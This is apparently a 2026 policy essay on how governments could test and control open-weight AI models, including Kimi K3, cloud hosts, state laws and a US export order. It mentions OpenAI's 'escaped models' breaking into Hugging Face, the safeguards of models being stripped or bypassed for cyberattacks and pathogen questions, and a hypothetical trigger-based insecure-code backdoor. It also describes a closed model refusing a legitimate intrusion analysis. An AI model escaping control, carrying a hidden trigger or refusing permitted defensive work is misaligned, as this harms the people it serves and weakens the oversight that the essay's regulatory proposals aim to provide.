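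Voluntary testing of open-weight models has been inadequate. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered system in which stronger evidence of a model's safety allows its developer to release it more openly.

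People who build on open models object mainly to bans, and the companies accept "proportionate safeguards" in their letter. But requiring models to pass a test bans those that fail, so their arguments against bans still apply. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that developers in the rest of the world would keep using the banned models, putting American researchers at a disadvantage. Attackers abroad would also keep using them.

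Defenders may also need these models. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to use an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model misclassified the work as hacking and refused. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A strict entry test might have kept GLM-5.2 out because of the same skill that made it useful. A regulator could exempt security teams, but a small company may not already have an exemption when it is attacked.

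Another objection is that tests of an open model's safeguards are pointless, because people can remove the safeguards in minutes. A researcher at CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can strip closed models of their safeguards too. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the developer of a closed model can notice and cut off the customer. A better answer is to remove the safeguards before the test, so that it measures the model an attacker would have. Some open models would then fail where a closed model with the same abilities passed, and the open models' developers would have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models themselves.

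Those who want Chinese models kept out altogether think the test measures the wrong thing, because a model could pass every test for biological weapons and still leave American companies dependent on a supplier that answers to Beijing. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a particular company, and testers who didn't mention that company would miss it.

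These worries are reasonable, but excluding models by nationality is a poor way to address the dangers the tests are meant to detect. An American open-weight model that can plan a cyberattack is just as useful to an attacker as a Chinese one. Just Security points out that a developer whose technology has been copied can complain to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market. Anthropic, which didn't sign the companies' letter, wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, but also wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Just Security regards the distillation measures as an indirect way of removing competitors. Anthropic would certainly gain from them, though the tests would apply to its own models too.

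### Where a condition could attach

Once the weights are public, a government can still put conditions on five kinds of people or companies.

| Point of control | What the state could demand | Whom it could penalise | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results and training records | The developer, through its paid services | Copies already made, and developers that earn nothing locally |
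| Download site | Refusal or removal of untested models | The site's operator | Foreign sites and copies people pass on |
| Cloud host | Tests of its own copy, incident reports, checks on customers | The host | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| Business that builds on the model | Disclosure, use of tested models only, incident reports | The business | Foreign businesses and models of unknown origin |
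| Private user | Not to keep or run a banned model | The user | Nearly everyone whose computer the police don't search |

The developer matters most before publication, because only it can hold the model back. It also has the only full record of how it trained the model. But it may lose little income if it is barred from the American market. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both told congressional investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

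The United States may gain leverage over Chinese open-weight developers as their licences change. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. The committee sees this as the point at which companies that adopted a cheap product become trapped, but payments under these agreements would also give the United States something to withhold. If 50 American companies each paid a developer $1 million a year, and a ban made those payments illegal, the developer would lose up to $50 million a year by refusing the safety tests.

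The Entity List is no substitute for such a threat, because it restricts what a company can buy from Americans but doesn't stop it from releasing its models for free. Zhipu is on the list and still published the model that overtook K3.

A ban could reach a download site such as Hugging Face, as MacCarthy argues, but it has to come early. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of the model, lists the weights at four bits per parameter. The download is therefore about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Removing K3 from every American site today would stop few of the people who already want it.

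K3 is much harder to run than to store. Holding its weights in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so hardly anyone can run it at home. Most users need a cloud host, which makes the host the most promising point of control for the largest models, though a poor one for small models that run on a laptop. Some users rent bare machines and load the model themselves, which costs $36 an hour for 18 chips at $2 per chip. The company that rents out the machines may not know which model is running.

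A host that sells access to K3 can do much of what a regulator would want. It can run safety evaluations on its own copy without Moonshot's help. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows that this is practical. The security company Irregular ran K3 itself on three sets of tests, which ranged from small technical tasks to finding flaws in real software. The host can also watch for misuse, close a customer's account and file incident reports about its own service.

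A host can't supply information it never had, such as what data Moonshot used, whether K3 learned from another company's model, or what dangerous behaviour engineers saw during training. It also can't recall anybody else's copy. If it discovers that K3 gives out a usable recipe for a nerve agent, it can stop its own service and warn the regulator, but other hosts may keep offering the model. EU rules don't require even this much of a cloud company that runs an unrestricted model unchanged, because the duties stay with the developer.

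Open weights make it easier to verify that a host has a tested version of a model. A regulator could publish a hash for each version that has passed, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. A host could then prove that its file was the tested one, and a single set of tests could serve every host. With a closed model, outsiders can't check which version is in use. However, harmless changes also alter the hash, and hosts often compress models to reduce running costs, so the regulator would need a quick way to approve such versions.

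Businesses that build on the models are easy to find and fine, but they may not know what they are using. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a customer who buys software written with Composer 2 has little reason to suspect a link to Moonshot, Kimi's developer. The Senate's defence bill tries to cover models derived from a restricted one, including by distillation. Distillation will be the hardest to prove, because the new model is trained on the old one's answers and needn't share any of its weights. A rule for businesses should also allow time to replace models, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

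MacCarthy compares a ban on private use of dangerous models with bans on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison works for ordinary users and companies, who would mostly switch to a lawful model. It works less well for the people the tests are meant to stop. A gun ban saves lives by making guns scarce, but seizing a copy of a model doesn't make the model scarce. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't reach hosts and users abroad and wants cooperation with China to deal with them. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if it made its safety rules a condition of access to its market.

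### Do the state laws reach Moonshot?

Some American states already regulate developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. These laws rely mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of them requires a developer to pass a test before entering the state's market.

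State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not exempt foreign companies, but some might fall below the thresholds. California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York uses the same revenue figure, and Illinois's law is similar.

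Moonshot's training compute can be estimated roughly. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a piece of text about as long as a short word. Irregular gives K3 104 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any given token. If Moonshot trained it on $T$ tokens, K3 exceeds the threshold only if

$$6 \times 104 \times 10^{9} \times T > 10^{26}$$

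which means about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an earlier model, on 15.5 trillion. Ten times as much text would still leave K3 just below the line, although later stages of training, which also count in California, could push it over. K3 therefore probably falls outside California's law, and outside the others if they count in the same way. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, and K3 would reach it with only 16 trillion tokens.

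Moonshot could be exempt from the heaviest duties because of its low revenue, even if its next model crosses the compute threshold. Free downloads add nothing to revenue, however many Americans use them. Alibaba's shopping business alone puts it far above the $500 million revenue threshold, so whether the heaviest duties apply to Qwen depends only on compute.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and a state attorney general would have to collect it from a company in Beijing. A cloud host in California that runs K3 has offices and bank accounts that the state could reach, but the three laws put the duties on the company that trained the model, and those duties don't pass to the host.

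### The Fable 5 order

A month before K3 appeared, the United States showed how a home state can cut off the supply of a closed model. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Reports soon followed that people could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

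Anthropic had no way to tell which users were American citizens, so it switched the models off for everyone. It chose to work with the government rather than sue. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June the controls on both models were lifted. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with such an order.

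The order applied by nationality, not location, so a geofence would not have solved the problem. About 7 per cent of people living in the United States are not citizens, so even a perfect geofence around the country would have let in millions of people whom the order seemed to exclude. It would also have shut out Americans travelling abroad. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and CEPA, an American think tank, argues that Anthropic could have complied only by firing them.

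A host state that wants a developer to exclude some users should choose a characteristic the developer can check. Location checks are imperfect but can be done within minutes. Checking age or nationality requires documents, which take time to collect and create a new store of sensitive data. If the developer can't exclude only the users the state specifies, it may withdraw the service from everybody, including people the state wanted to retain access.

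The order also hurt users whose governments had no say in it. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the American government because its Canadian teams had lost access. A spokesman for the European Commission said the case underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that "trusted partners" might get privileged access to the newest models. CEPA warns that allies would then have to compete for places on a list that Washington could change at will.

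*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that in July the administration began deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

This weakens a host state's main threat, which is to exclude an American developer that won't file safety evaluations, because the American government can end the service first, for its own reasons. The developer may also be unable to comply. Conner lists as an open question whether the American review framework stops developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, a British or Korean regulator that demands access before release would be asking the developer to break an arrangement with its home state, and few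 developers would do that to stay in a smaller market.

Host states can protect themselves by making sure that hospitals and ministries can switch to another model, preferably one from a different home state. Open-weight models are attractive backups because no government can switch off a copy that a hospital runs itself. This also makes them hard to regulate, so a country that relies on them will have to do more of the testing at home. That country may also stop getting new models. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would leave other countries with the copies they already have.
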